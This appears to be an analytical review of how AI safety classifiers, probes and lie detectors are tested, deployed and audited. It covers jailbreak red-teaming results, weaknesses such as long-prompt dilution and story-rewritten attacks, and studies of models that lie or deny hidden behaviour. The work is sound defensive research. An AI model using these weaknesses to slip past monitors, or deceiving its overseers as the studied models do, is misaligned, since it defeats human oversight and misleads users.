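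Besides preventing false alarms, adding harmless examples written from the rules improved the classifiers' robustness to attacks by over 40 per cent. A likely reason is that a classifier trained without them gives harmless chemistry questions high scores, so it needs a higher threshold to keep false alarms within limits, which lets more attacks through. However, an automatic attack generator produced "benign" examples so similar to the harmful topics that they made the labels unreliable, and the team excluded its output from a later version.

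*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes an open classifier from the company Astroware AI that relies heavily on such near misses. Its constitution has 2,940 subcategories. Of its 1,259,451 synthetic prompts, 35 per cent are harmful, 48 per cent are harmless but close to a harmful topic, and 17 per cent are ordinary requests. Each harmful subcategory has a harmless counterpart with the same topic and much of the same vocabulary but a different purpose. The counterpart of arson, for example, is fire investigation, so a classifier that only looks for words like "accelerant" will get one of the two wrong.

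### Blind spots in held-out synthetic text

A test on held-out synthetic text shares the gaps in the training set, like any test within a simulation. Both sets of text may lack a kind of harm that the rules omit, or a way of writing that the language model never uses.

The training data for an early version of HaloGuard included translations of only the harmful prompts, so the classifier learned to treat non-Latin script as a sign of harm. It flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" with near certainty. A test set made the same way would not have revealed this error, because every Chinese prompt in it would have been harmful.

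Labels can also be wrong in both sets. A model asked to translate a prompt into Swahili refused in Swahili. The filter checked for English phrases, so it missed the refusal, which entered the data as a harmless prompt. The developers later added a filter for refusals in other languages.

They also put each prompt, its harmless counterpart, its rewritten versions and all its translations in the same training, evaluation or test set. Otherwise the test would partly measure whether the classifier recognised a topic from training. Even so, the 10,451 test prompts follow the same constitution as the training prompts.

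### Tests with new attacks

Sharma and colleagues tried to test their classifiers on unfamiliar attacks by building 5,681 jailbreak attempts from techniques they had kept out of the training data. They used only attempts that drew a harmful answer from a model without safety training, so a classifier gets no credit for stopping attacks that would have failed anyway. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 14 per cent of these attempts by itself and over 95 per cent with the classifiers.

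The 95 per cent is a kind of recall, but only for this set of attacks, which all pursue the same ten questions about chemical weapons. If the 5,681 attempts were independent, the sampling error would be about half a percentage point. But the effective sample size for judging how the classifiers handle other questions is closer to ten.

The held-out attempts were also less new to the classifier that reads answers than to the one that reads requests, because the techniques alter the user's request, while the resulting answers could still resemble those in the training data. The classifier that reads answers did better on the held-out attempts than on the rest.

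The main test also differed from real use in that it used complete answers, whereas in practice the second classifier reads an answer while the model is writing it and can stop it midway. To check the effect of this difference, the team used a set of 10,000 complete answers, of which the system blocked 96.7 per cent. They cut each blocked answer off at the point where the classifier would have intervened, and a language model judged that 117 of the shortened answers already contained harmful information. Counting these as failures lowers the share blocked to about 95.5 per cent.

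Human testers can try things that no automatic test includes. Anthropic invited 405 people to get answers to ten questions about weapons of mass destruction from a model protected by classifiers, and offered up to $15,000 for an approach that worked on all ten. About 183 people actively took part, spending an estimated 3,000 hours or more. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model gave.

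One report seemed to succeed only because a fault in the surrounding software let text through for a moment after the classifier had flagged it. Testing the classifier alone would not have revealed this fault.

However, the classifiers in this trial refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic, so nobody could have released them. Sharma and colleagues report results for three versions, and each had a different test:

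| Version | Test against attacks | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype for several kinds of weapon | Human testers, over 3,000 hours | About 44% |
| Improved version for several kinds of weapon | A sample of prompts from the human trial | About 1.74% |
| Improved version for chemical weapons only | Automatic tests, including 5,681 held-out attempts | 0.38 points more than without classifiers |

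The improved version in the second row blocked more of the sampled prompts than the prototype did. But the testers had written those prompts to get past the prototype, and they might have found other weaknesses in the improved version if they had tested it. The results therefore don't show that a single classifier both withstood 3,000 hours of human testing and refused few ordinary requests.

### A second round of human testing

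Anthropic's next paper, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), closed this gap by having people attack the same system whose refusals it measured on real traffic. A linear probe, which needs little compute, checks the language model's internal signals in every exchange and passes about 5.5 per cent of traffic to a larger classifier, which checks each answer together with the conversation that led to it.

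The team compared four systems by counting serious failures, meaning approaches that got answers to more than five of eight test questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give:

| System | Attempts | Serious failures | Failures per 1,000 attempts | Refusals on production traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous design | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
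| Small classifier, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

The failure counts are too small to establish Cunningham and colleagues' conclusion that the final system is the most robust of the four. If it failed as often as the previous design, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 serious failures on average, with a 12 per cent chance of one or none. The attempts also aren't independent, since one person may submit thousands of variations on an idea.

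The number of failures found also depends on who is testing. In the paid programme, nobody found a single approach that got the third system to give fully detailed answers to all eight questions. Expert testers outside the programme found such approaches, but needed substantial effort and automated tools.

For its automatic tests, the team used about 7,000 exchanges from human testers whose work had never entered the training data. This separates test data from training data more strictly than holding back random exchanges would, because one person's attempts tend to resemble each other. However, when the team combined the probe with a larger classifier, it chose their weights based on results from these same exchanges. This probably biased the combination's test results only slightly, because equal weights did almost as well.

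### Counting refusals on real traffic

The first paper's 0.38-point increase in refusals comes from 5,000 random conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. The classifiers added 19 refusals to those the model would have made anyway. Because 19 is a small number, the true increase could be between about 0.2 and 0.6 points.

This figure is a change in the refusal rate, not a false positive rate, because some of the 19 refusals could have been correct. But nearly all of them must have been false alarms. Even if one conversation in 10,000 were a real attempt to get help with chemical weapons, 5,000 conversations would contain an average of only 0.5 such attempts.

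An average over all users also understates how often the classifiers block chemists' questions. Of 1,000 chemistry queries from real conversations in WildChat, they blocked 3.4 per cent in addition to those the model itself refused. They flagged 1.5 per cent of questions in one chemistry exam set and 26 per cent in another, graduate-level set. At the same thresholds, a service used by many professional chemists would therefore have far more false alarms than Claude.ai.

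Cunningham and colleagues used WildChat to set thresholds, calibrating the classifiers in their comparisons to refuse 0.1 per cent of its conversations. The first three systems in the table then refused between 0.036 and 0.073 per cent of production traffic, below the 0.1 per cent target. In contrast, the thresholds that Tehabsim and colleagues had set on curated prompts produced too many false alarms on real ones. A plausible reason for the difference is that WildChat, like production traffic, consists of real conversations.

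Cunningham and colleagues compare their final system's refusal rate of 0.05 per cent with the 0.38 per cent in the earlier paper. Most of this difference doesn't come from the new design, because their own version of the previous design refused only 0.073 per cent. That version had different thresholds, a different constitution and partly different underlying models from the system in the earlier paper, and any of these could explain its lower rate.

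### Shadow deployment

The final system's 0.05 per cent figure comes from a shadow deployment, in which a classifier runs on live traffic and logs its decisions without affecting users. Anthropic ran one on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. Unlike a test on stored conversations, a shadow deployment uses current traffic and runs the whole system under realistic conditions. If the thresholds are badly wrong, the developer finds out before the system wrongly refuses any user.

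The published result is a flag rate, which counts true and false alarms together. In each of these invented cases, a classifier flags 50 of 100,000 exchanges, or 0.05 per cent:

| Harmful exchanges | Harmful ones flagged | False alarms | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 46 | 8% | 80% |
| 40 | 36 | 14 | 72% | 90% |
| 200 | 40 | 10 | 80% | 20% |

The flag rate is good evidence that the classifier meets a demanding standard for false alarms on Anthropic's traffic. At most 50 of the roughly 100,000 harmless exchanges can have been flagged, so the false positive rate is about 0.05 per cent or lower.

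A developer who labels the 50 flagged exchanges can tell the first case from the other two. To tell the second from the third, reviewers also have to read exchanges the classifier let through. A random sample of 1,900 of these would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one harmful exchange in the third case, and about a 7 per cent chance in the second.

A low flag rate can therefore occur with either high or low recall. The tests against attacks give some reason to expect high recall, but only for attacks like the ones the testers tried, and nobody knows how closely these resemble what people with harmful aims write.

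### Tests on public benchmarks

HaloGuard's evaluation uses public benchmarks, which are collections of prompts that people or programs have labelled as harmful or harmless. It includes no shadow deployment or other test on live traffic. The closest substitute is ToxicChat, a benchmark of prompts from real users. Both versions of the classifier scored lowest on it, with an F1 of 83.5 per cent for the smaller version and 84.5 for the larger, compared with averages of 90.9 and 92.1 over all seven benchmarks.

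The larger version still beat the best rival by 8.9 points on ToxicChat and 7.3 points on WildGuardTest, its two largest leads. The developers had modeled the style of their synthetic prompts on the training portions of both collections, though they excluded the test portions. Some of the lead may therefore come from the synthetic prompts resembling the test prompts in style. But the classifier also led by 6.4 points on OpenAI's moderation benchmark, which isn't among the listed sources of style, so the resemblance probably doesn't explain the whole lead.

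The smaller version had a false positive rate of 4.3 per cent on the English benchmarks. At that rate, a million harmless prompts would produce 43,000 false alarms, but the rate on ordinary traffic could be much lower because benchmarks contain many deliberately difficult prompts. In the developers' tests in other languages, the smaller version flagged 68.5 per cent of safe prompts in South Asian languages such as Hindi and Tamil, and 62.7 per cent in Southeast Asian ones. The training data by then included harmless prompts in all of these languages, so balancing the data had not solved the earlier problem with translated text.

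The developers argue that many of the classifier's apparent errors on benchmarks are labelling errors in the benchmarks. They reviewed 1,420 cases in which the classifier disagreed with a benchmark and judged the benchmark wrong in 51.5 per cent. One label, for instance, marked "Tell me a joke about men" as harmful. After these corrections, the smaller version's miss rate fell from 9.5 to 3.1 per cent and its false positive rate from 4.3 to 3.2 per cent.

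Some of those labels look wrong, but reviewing only the disagreements biases the result in the classifier's favour. If annotators often mark harmless prompts as harmful, the classifier must have agreed with some of their mistakes. Those cases still count as correct detections, but would become false positives in a full review. The reviewers also judged each prompt by HaloGuard's own constitution, so the corrected figures measure agreement with its developers' definition of harm. A fairer check would also include a random sample of agreements, preferably with the classifier's decisions hidden from the reviewers.

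### Replaying real conversations through a new model

A classifier that screens answers faces another difficulty when a company releases a new language model. The new model's answers may differ from those of its predecessor, and there is no live traffic to run the classifier on yet. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has developed a way to generate realistic answers in advance. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe the procedure:

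1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, and remove information that identifies the users.
2. Cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages.
3. Have the new model write the next answer.
4. Use another language model, the grader, to count how often the answers contain each kind of misbehaviour.
5. After release, apply the same grader to real traffic and compare the rates.

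The team used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, all from users who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. The team excluded business accounts, API traffic, temporary chats and conversations with attached files, so the results may not hold for these.

According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median prediction was off by a factor of 1.5. For a true rate of 10 in 100,000, that would be a prediction of about 7 or 15. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was a factor of 21, for a behaviour in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator and presents this as a search. OpenAI had predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 and later found 35.2.

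When Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4, the rates still differed from those in real use. They conclude that the largest errors came mainly from differences between the simulated and real environments, such as how web tools behaved, rather than from changes in what users wrote. Without these differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

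The predictions were also compared with a simple baseline, which assumed that the new model would misbehave exactly as often as the old one. For GPT-5.4, replay was closer than the baseline in 11 of 20 categories, but no better on average. Replay was more useful where behaviour changed, and was closer in 8 of the 11 categories whose rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5.

These experiments test how a language model behaves, not how well a safety classifier works, but a developer could run a classifier on the regenerated answers. This would give a flag rate for the new model before release, and people could label a sample of the flagged answers to estimate precision. Replay would especially suit Cunningham and colleagues' probe, because the probe reads one particular model's internal signals and can't be tested on a new model with stored conversations alone.

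Like any random sample, replay can miss rare harms. OpenAI does not expect it to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than one in 200,000 messages, and recommends attack tests for those. The old conversations also can't include attacks that people devise only after seeing the new model. The same grader counts misbehaviour before and after release, so a mistake it makes consistently would affect both rates and might not show up in the comparison.

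Researchers outside OpenAI can try a version of this with public data. When OpenAI used 100,000 WildChat conversations instead of its own recent traffic, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, but this version could still help an outside auditor detect a large change.

### Figures that companies publish

Companies usually describe their safety tests in a system card, a document that accompanies a new model. OpenAI's system cards include results on "Challenging Prompts", real prompts on which earlier models misbehaved. Williams and colleagues examined how well these results predict whether a kind of disallowed content will become more or less common in use. Among categories whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the results predicted the right direction 54 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for replay. Tests on difficult prompts can reveal weaknesses, but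 they are poor at predicting how often those weaknesses will matter in use.

A fall in a classifier's flag rate doesn't show what happened to its recall. When a classifier flags a biology question to Claude Fable 5, the system hands it to a less capable model, a switch Anthropic calls a fallback. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an August update reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85 per cent in the company's testing. This is a large improvement for users with harmless questions, but either a better classifier or a higher threshold could have produced the drop.

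Park reports in *Anthropic tightens and loosens Fable 5 biology safeguards* that Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution and retrained it. New rules can change which label is correct for a question (concept shift), so a fair comparison of the two versions would require relabelling one set of questions under the new rules and running both classifiers on it.

Comparing companies is harder still. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, finds no agreed way to judge whether such safeguards work. It recommends that companies report results on shared benchmarks, separately for each category of biological risk, along with false positive rates on harmless prompts. Shared benchmarks would give every company the same mix of prompts. The mix currently differs, so one company's 0.05 per cent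 cannot be compared with another's 4.3 per cent.

Even a standard figure would apply only to the version tested. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* describes an outside test of how AI models respond to biology requests at three levels of risk. The scores changed from one day to the next, which SecureBio takes as evidence that companies modify their safeguards after release.

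## Why do safety classifiers that pass their tests fail in use?

A safety classifier usually fails in use because its inputs differ from its test inputs in an identifiable way. For example, they may be much longer, or a language model may have written them instead of a person. Researchers have reproduced several of these differences in experiments, so readers can compare how many missed cases and false alarms each one causes.

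### Inputs longer than those in training

Probes are small classifiers that take a language model's internal signals as input. They need little extra computation because the model already computes those signals. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that Google DeepMind developed to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in users' prompts to its Gemini models.

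Gemini accepts prompts of about a million tokens (words or pieces of words), enough for several code repositories. Training a probe on prompts that long cost 22 times as much as training on short ones, so the team trained most of its probes on short prompts and conversations, then tested them on long prompts as well.

Instead of splitting one collection of examples at random, Kramár and colleagues gave the training, validation and test sets different contents:

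| Kind of prompt | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Short attacks | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Harmless short questions about security | Yes | No | Yes |
| Conversations of several turns, harmless and malicious | Yes | No | Yes |
| Long prompts, harmless and malicious | No | No | Yes |
| Attacks disguised with known jailbreaks | No | No | Yes |
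| Attacks rewritten as stories | No | No | Yes |

Even the ordinary short prompts differed between sets. The training prompts came from one Google service, and the validation and test prompts came from user traffic on another. The validation set used only non-coding prompts from that traffic, and the test set used only coding prompts. The team chose each probe's threshold on the validation set, so it could not tune the threshold to the kinds of prompt in the test set.

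These are some of the error rates on the test set:

| Classifier | Ordinary short prompts flagged | Long harmless prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, plain average | 1.1% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% |
| Attention probe | 0.3% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% |
| MultiMax probe | 0.3% | 7.8% | 15.3% | 0.4% | 30.5% |
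| Rolling-means attention probe | 0.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% |
| Attention probe also trained on long prompts | 0.6% | 1.2% | 9.4% | 1.3% | 29.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with written instructions | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% |

A developer who had tested the attention probe only on short prompts would have expected it to miss one attack in ten, but it missed almost nine in ten on long prompts.

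The reason lies in how a probe combines its scores for individual tokens. If token *j* has a score *s*ⱼ and a weight *a*ⱼ, the attention probe's score for the whole prompt is essentially

Σ *a*ⱼ*s*ⱼ / Σ *a*ⱼ.

The linear probe weights every token equally, while the attention probe learns to give suspicious tokens more weight. If a harmful request has 100 tokens, each with 100 times the weight of an ordinary token, it makes up 92 per cent of the total weight in a 1,000-token prompt. In a 900,000-token prompt, it makes up about 1 per cent, so the harmless text around it determines the score.

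The MultiMax probe avoids this dilution by taking the highest token score from each of its scoring functions and adding these up, instead of averaging over tokens. But a long prompt has more harmless tokens that could score high by accident. If one in a million did, a 1,000-token prompt would have a 0.1 per cent chance of a false alarm and a 900,000-token prompt a 59 per cent chance. One probe, trained with attention weights and then switched to the maximum, missed no long attacks but flagged 44 per cent of long harmless prompts.

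The rolling-means probe takes the highest weighted average over any ten consecutive tokens, so the rest of the prompt can't dilute a harmful passage and a single odd token has less influence. Trained without long prompts, it performed nearly as well as the attention probe trained with them. AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites and tests programs, independently produced similar designs that use maxima.

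A single summary figure would have hidden most of the attention probe's failure. The team combined all the error rates into one weighted error, counting false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks. This weighted error was 3.5 per cent for the attention probe and 2.6 per cent for the rolling-means probe. The weights are reasonable for a service with few attackers, but they mean that the error rate for each kind of prompt has to be examined separately.

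The long-prompt results may slightly overstate how well the new designs work, because Kramár and colleagues designed the rolling-means probe to solve the long-prompt problem and picked it for further experiments after comparing the designs on the test data.

### Unfamiliar attacks and the cascade

Not all of the other new kinds of prompt in the test set made attacks harder to detect. When the team applied published jailbreak techniques to the short attacks, the linear probe's miss rate rose from 14 to 70 per cent, but the rolling-means probe's fell from 8.6 to 2.4 per cent, perhaps because the added text itself resembled an attack. The rolling-means probe's good result on jailbreaks did not carry over to another unfamiliar kind of attack. It missed 42 per cent of attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories.

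Gemini 2.5 Flash missed only 21 per cent of the rewritten attacks, and about half as many multi-turn attacks as the rolling-means probe, probably because a large language model is trained on far more varied text than a probe is. But Flash is too expensive to run on every prompt, so the team combined the two in a cascade with two thresholds. The system treats a prompt as harmless if the probe's score is below the lower threshold, and as an attack if the score is above the upper threshold. Flash classifies the prompts in between.

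When the probe referred 8 per cent of prompts to Flash, the weighted error was lower than for either classifier alone. A cascade that cost about a fiftieth as much as running Flash on every prompt also had a lower error than Flash. The confidence intervals for most of these settings overlap, so the evidence is stronger for the cost saving than for the gain in accuracy.

A cascade helps only if the probe gives uncertain scores to the cases it gets wrong. If a probe gives a long attack the same low score as ordinary code, the cascade never passes the attack to Flash, so the redesigned probe is still necessary. Kramár and colleagues report that their findings informed the probes Google now uses in its public Gemini services.

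### Text from a different source

A classifier trained on human writing may not recognise the same subject in text from a language model. Zhang and Ren (2025), in *Challenges and Remedies of Domain-Specific Classifiers as LLM Guardrails*, studied this problem in a detector for text about self-harm, developed at IBM. They trained it on Reddit posts, using posts from a forum about suicide as positive examples and posts from a forum for teenagers as negative ones. Then they ran it on 20,000 items from the logs of an internal AI service, which included users' prompts and the model's answers on a wide range of subjects.

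The last column shows a second version, which they retrained after seeing these results:

| | Reddit posts, first version | Service logs, first version | Service logs, retrained version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 96.0% | 36.0% | 93.3% |
| False positive rate | 1.8% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| Precision | 98.1% | 30.2% | 82.2% |

Zhang and Ren say that such detectors become almost unusable in practice because they refuse too much. In their figures for this detector, however, the serious failure is the fall in recall, from 96 per cent on Reddit to 36 per cent on the logs. Going by their percentages, only 89 of the 20,000 log items were about self-harm. The first version found 32 of them, missed 57 and flagged 74 harmless items. Precision fell because positives were so rare, even though the false positive rate was lower than on Reddit. With the recall and false positive rate from Reddit, precision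 on the logs would have been even lower, about 20 per cent.

To find out whether machine-written text was the cause, Zhang and Ren had a language model paraphrase the Reddit test posts. Recall fell from 96 to 70 per cent, while the false positive rate hardly changed. To check that the paraphrases kept the meaning, they compared numerical representations of each post and its paraphrase, and over 98 per cent of pairs were highly similar. However, in both examples they print, the paraphrase is less than half as long as the original and leaves out several sentences. Some of the fall in recall may therefore come from missing content rather than machine style.

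The definition of a positive also changed, which is a concept shift. On Reddit, a post's label depended only on its forum. In the logs, five people read each item, and Zhang and Ren kept only the items on which all five agreed. This filter removed ambiguous items, so the detector probably performed worse on the complete traffic than the table shows.

They collected harmless log items that the first version had flagged, added them to the training data as a third class, "neutral", and retrained the classifier. The retrained version missed six of the 89 positives. The paper doesn't say whether the log items used for training were kept out of the 20,000 used for testing, so the improvement may be overstated. It also doesn't explain why recall rose so much when all the added examples were harmless.

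A classifier trained on text from one language model can also perform worse on text from another. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, trained probes to detect lies in a model's answers. A probe trained mostly on answers from other, more advanced models was worse at separating lies from truth in the monitored model's own answers. For an 8-billion-parameter model, a threshold that caught nearly all the lies also flagged more than half of the truthful answers. Training the probe on the monitored model's own answers greatly reduced these false alarms.

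### Updates to the underlying model

If a developer updates a language model, the same text may produce different internal signals from those the old probe was trained on. In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) simulated such a change. They used language models to turn online comments into embeddings, which are lists of about 900 numbers that represent a text, and scaled each embedding to a vector length of 1. They trained a simple classifier to recognise toxic comments from these embeddings, then added random noise to the embeddings of the test comments.

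The classifier's AUROC fell from 0.85 to 0.50, which is no better than guessing. Its mean confidence, the average probability it gave to its own answers, fell by only 14 per cent, from 0.85 to 0.73. Its confidence was above 0.8 on 72 per cent of its wrong answers. Noise moves a comment's score up or down at random, so many comments end up on the wrong side of the threshold but far from it. A developer monitoring only mean confidence might have noticed just a modest decline.

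Sahoo and colleagues describe the noise as very small, equivalent to turning each embedding by about 1 degree. Their formula implies something much larger. It adds noise with a standard deviation *σ* to each of the *d* numbers separately, so the total length of the noise is about

*σ*√*d* = 0.02 × √896 ≈ 0.6.

That is 60 per cent of the embedding's length and turns it by about 31 degrees. By the same formula, *σ* = 0.01 turns the embedding by about 17 degrees, yet AUROC fell by less than 5 per cent at that noise level. If the experiment followed the formula, the classifier was much more robust than the paper suggests.

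Random noise is also a doubtful model of an update. It shifts each text's embedding independently, whereas an updated model processes all texts with the same new parameters, so the embeddings of similar texts are likely to shift in similar ways. The team tested one systematic change, adding the same small vector to every embedding. This should hardly affect AUROC, because it shifts all of a linear classifier's scores by nearly the same amount, which barely changes their ranking. Yet the paper reports that AUROC fell to about 0.5 for every type of drift at its maximum strength, so the code may not have matched the published formula.

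Real updates also vary in how much they change the embeddings. A brief round of further training might leave them almost unchanged, while retraining from scratch could give the same text completely different numbers and make the old classifier useless. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that real updates may behave differently from their noise and list the size of real drift as an open question. To measure it, a developer could run one set of labelled texts through two successive versions of a model and apply the old classifier to both. Until someone reports such tests, the experiment shows that a classifier can fail while staying confident, but not how often updates cause this.

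The paper also claims that training a model to follow instructions makes toxic text harder to detect from the model's embeddings. But it compares an untuned model with 0.6 billion parameters and a tuned one with 4 billion, so the difference in size could be the cause.

One way to avoid the problem is to keep the old model and run the classifier on its signals. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained their language models further but computed the lie-detection probe's scores by running the new answers through the original model. Retraining the probe on the updated model's signals gave nearly the same results. Using the old model requires running a second model on every answer, which cancels much of the compute saved by using a probe. A classifier that reads only text doesn't have this problem, although it may still do worse if the updated model writes differently.

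### Lies that nobody asked for

Researchers who build lie detectors need examples of a language model saying something it has reason to believe is false. The easiest way to get them is to tell the model to lie. Hollinsworth and colleagues used invented scenarios in which an AI assistant knows an embarrassing fact and a user asks a question that cannot be answered honestly without addressing it. Most of the lies came from models instructed to deceive, but some models also misled the user without being told to.

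Across all lies, the probe had an AUROC of 0.94 for a model with 8 billion parameters and 0.98 for one with 70 billion. The team then paired each lie with a truthful answer in the same scenario. The probe scored the lie higher in 90 to 100 per cent of pairs when the lie was instructed, but in only 53 to 72 per cent when it was spontaneous. At the threshold in use, it flagged 9 per cent of the smaller model's spontaneous lies and 2 per cent of the larger model's.

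This did not show in the overall AUROC because spontaneous lies were rare, making up 122 of the larger model's 2,928 lies in the test set. A detector that was perfect on the instructed lies and no better than chance on the spontaneous ones would still have an AUROC of 0.98.

Hollinsworth and colleagues do not regard this as strong evidence that the detector is broken, because the spontaneous lies were subtle and most misled by omission, euphemism or emphasis. In one example, a logistics assistant had let through explosives hidden in religious donations, and the answer labelled deceptive disclosed this in nearly the same words as the truthful one. Some of the detector's apparent misses may therefore be labelling errors. The experiment also can't separate the effect of subtlety from the effect of instructions.

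To get more reliable labels, Cooney, Africa and Irving of the UK's AI Security Institute trained 13 models to behave in a hidden way and deny it when asked (*Did you lie?*, 2026). They checked that the models' written reasoning, which users would not see, contradicted the denials. One model reasoned that the user was female and chose feminine endings in a French translation, but claimed not to know the user's gender.

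The team tested four detectors on these models and on models it had instructed to lie. It scored them by balanced accuracy, which is the average of recall and the share of truthful answers left unflagged, so guessing scores 0.5. Three of the detectors used a model's internal signals or the probabilities it gave to its answers. On instructed lies, these three had median scores between 0.81 and 0.85. On lies from the trained models, the medians were 0.50 and 0.52 for two existing methods and 0.65 for the team's new one.

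The fourth detector, a language model that read the written reasoning, scored 0.82 on the trained lies. Cooney and colleagues caution that this score is partly due to their method, because they kept only models whose reasoning revealed the lie. A model that also hid its purpose in its reasoning would be harder to catch.

Cooney and colleagues also repeated an earlier test and found that it had overstated a detector's performance because of a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had reported in 2025 that the detector, a probe, caught at least 96 per cent of lies at a false positive rate of 1 per cent. Correcting the code reduced the figure to 73.2 per cent.

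Training on lies that a model tells of its own accord should prevent these failures if artificial examples are their only cause. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) came close to testing this in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*. They put models under pressure in 12 kinds of situation, for example by threatening a chess program with deletion if it played too well. They counted an answer as a possible lie if it contradicted what the model had said when asked neutrally, then had another language model review the label.

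Hopkins and colleagues trained models to recognise their own lies, using half the types of lie for training and the rest for testing. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types seen in training, but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on unseen types, barely better than asking the same model without extra training. Adding more varied training data did not help. A detector trained on one kind of false claim of inability worked on another kind, but not on unrelated types of lie. The researchers conclude that the detectors had learned the surface form of each situation instead of a general sign of lying.

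The labels are uncertain, since the review changed about a quarter of them, and a model playing a role may not be lying in the ordinary sense. But mislabelling alone can't easily explain why the detectors did well on familiar types and much worse on others. A larger model without special training had an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99 when asked whether it had lied. The trained detectors were language models, and larger language models given only written instructions often did better.

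### Users who adapt

People who want a harmful answer may reword a request after a refusal, and they may tell others what worked. The reworded requests are still harmful, so this is a form of covariate shift, and the classifier itself causes it. Astronomers don't have this problem, because stars don't change their appearance when a classifier improves.

A simple model shows why a fixed test then overstates protection. Let *q*ₖ be the share of harmful requests that use method *k*, and *r*ₖ the classifier's recall for that method. Overall recall is

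*r* = Σ *q*ₖ*r*ₖ.

Suppose that 90 per cent of the requests in a test use a method that the classifier catches 99 per cent of the time, and the rest use one that it catches 20 per cent of the time. Recall in the test is 91 per cent. If half of the people using the first method switch to the second, recall falls to about 56 per cent, and if all of them switch, it falls to 20 per cent. The classifier and its recall for each method haven't changed, but more of the requests now use the method it catches less often.

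Recall per request is also a poor measure of how many determined people a classifier stops, because they can try repeatedly. If a classifier had a 95 per cent chance of catching each attempt, independently of the others, someone who made 20 attempts would have a 64 per cent chance of getting at least one through. Real attempts are not independent, because a classifier tends to treat similar wordings alike, so the actual chance depends on how much the attempts differ.

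Kramár and colleagues state that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks, and cite research suggesting that doing so may be extremely difficult. Even their test with attacks rewritten as stories was milder than an adaptive attack, because Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote each story in one attempt, without learning how the probe had responded. Human testing before release includes some adaptation, but only by the participants and only while the test lasts.

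Harmless users adapt too. A chemist whose questions keep triggering refusals may learn to phrase them differently or move to another service. The false positive rate on live traffic then falls, even though the classifier would still flag the original questions.

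## How can a deployed safety classifier be monitored and audited?

Live traffic arrives without labels, so a classifier can lose most of its recall without an error message. To detect this, an operator has to keep records, have people label some of the traffic, and repeat the tests whenever something changes.

### The steps of an audit

An audit starts with a log in which the operator records each exchange's score, the threshold, the classifier's version, and the language and length of the text. The operator can then see a jump in the flag rate within hours, but can't tell from the log whether the flags are right.

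The log should also record whether the classifier returned a score. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, used reasoning models, which write out hidden working before they answer, as safety classifiers. With an output limit of 16 tokens, three of these models returned no valid score for any of 100 prompts because the hidden working used up the limit. Software that replaces an empty answer with a default score would hide this failure. One model, o3, returned valid scores for half of the harmless prompts at a limit of 46 tokens, but needed 117 tokens to do the same for harmful prompts with an added attack string, so at limits in between it would fail mostly on the attacks.

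The next step is to label random samples of flagged and unflagged exchanges on a regular schedule, such as weekly. With 200 flagged exchanges a week, a fall in precision from 64 to 50 per cent is nearly three standard errors, so the operator would usually notice it immediately. A fall in recall takes much longer to detect, and recall may change again before reviewers have labelled enough unflagged exchanges. Reviewers' standards can also drift, which the operator can check by mixing in exchanges that the same reviewers labelled months earlier.

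The operator then breaks the error rates down by language, topic and length. Suppose 95 per cent of harmful exchanges are in English and the rest are in Tamil, and the classifier's recall is 90 per cent in English but 20 per cent in Tamil. Overall recall is 86.5 per cent, which hides the failure in Tamil. A breakdown by length would have shown that an attention probe for Gemini missed almost nine in ten long attacks. But a breakdown reveals failures only in the categories someone thought to list, and each category needs its own labelled exchanges.

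Appeals also provide information about false positives. Davy's *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* describes a quarter in late 2024 when Meta's actions against nudity and sexual content roughly doubled, to 66.6 million. The number of appeals stayed level, but successful appeals more than doubled, which suggests that wrongful removals had increased. Davy warns against calculating precision from such figures, because many people never appeal and some groups appeal more than others. According to eucrim's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act*, independent bodies overturned the platform's decision in 52 per cent of resolved disputes, but for the same reason this figure is not an error rate. Appeals provide almost no information about recall, since people whose harmful requests got through have no reason to complain.

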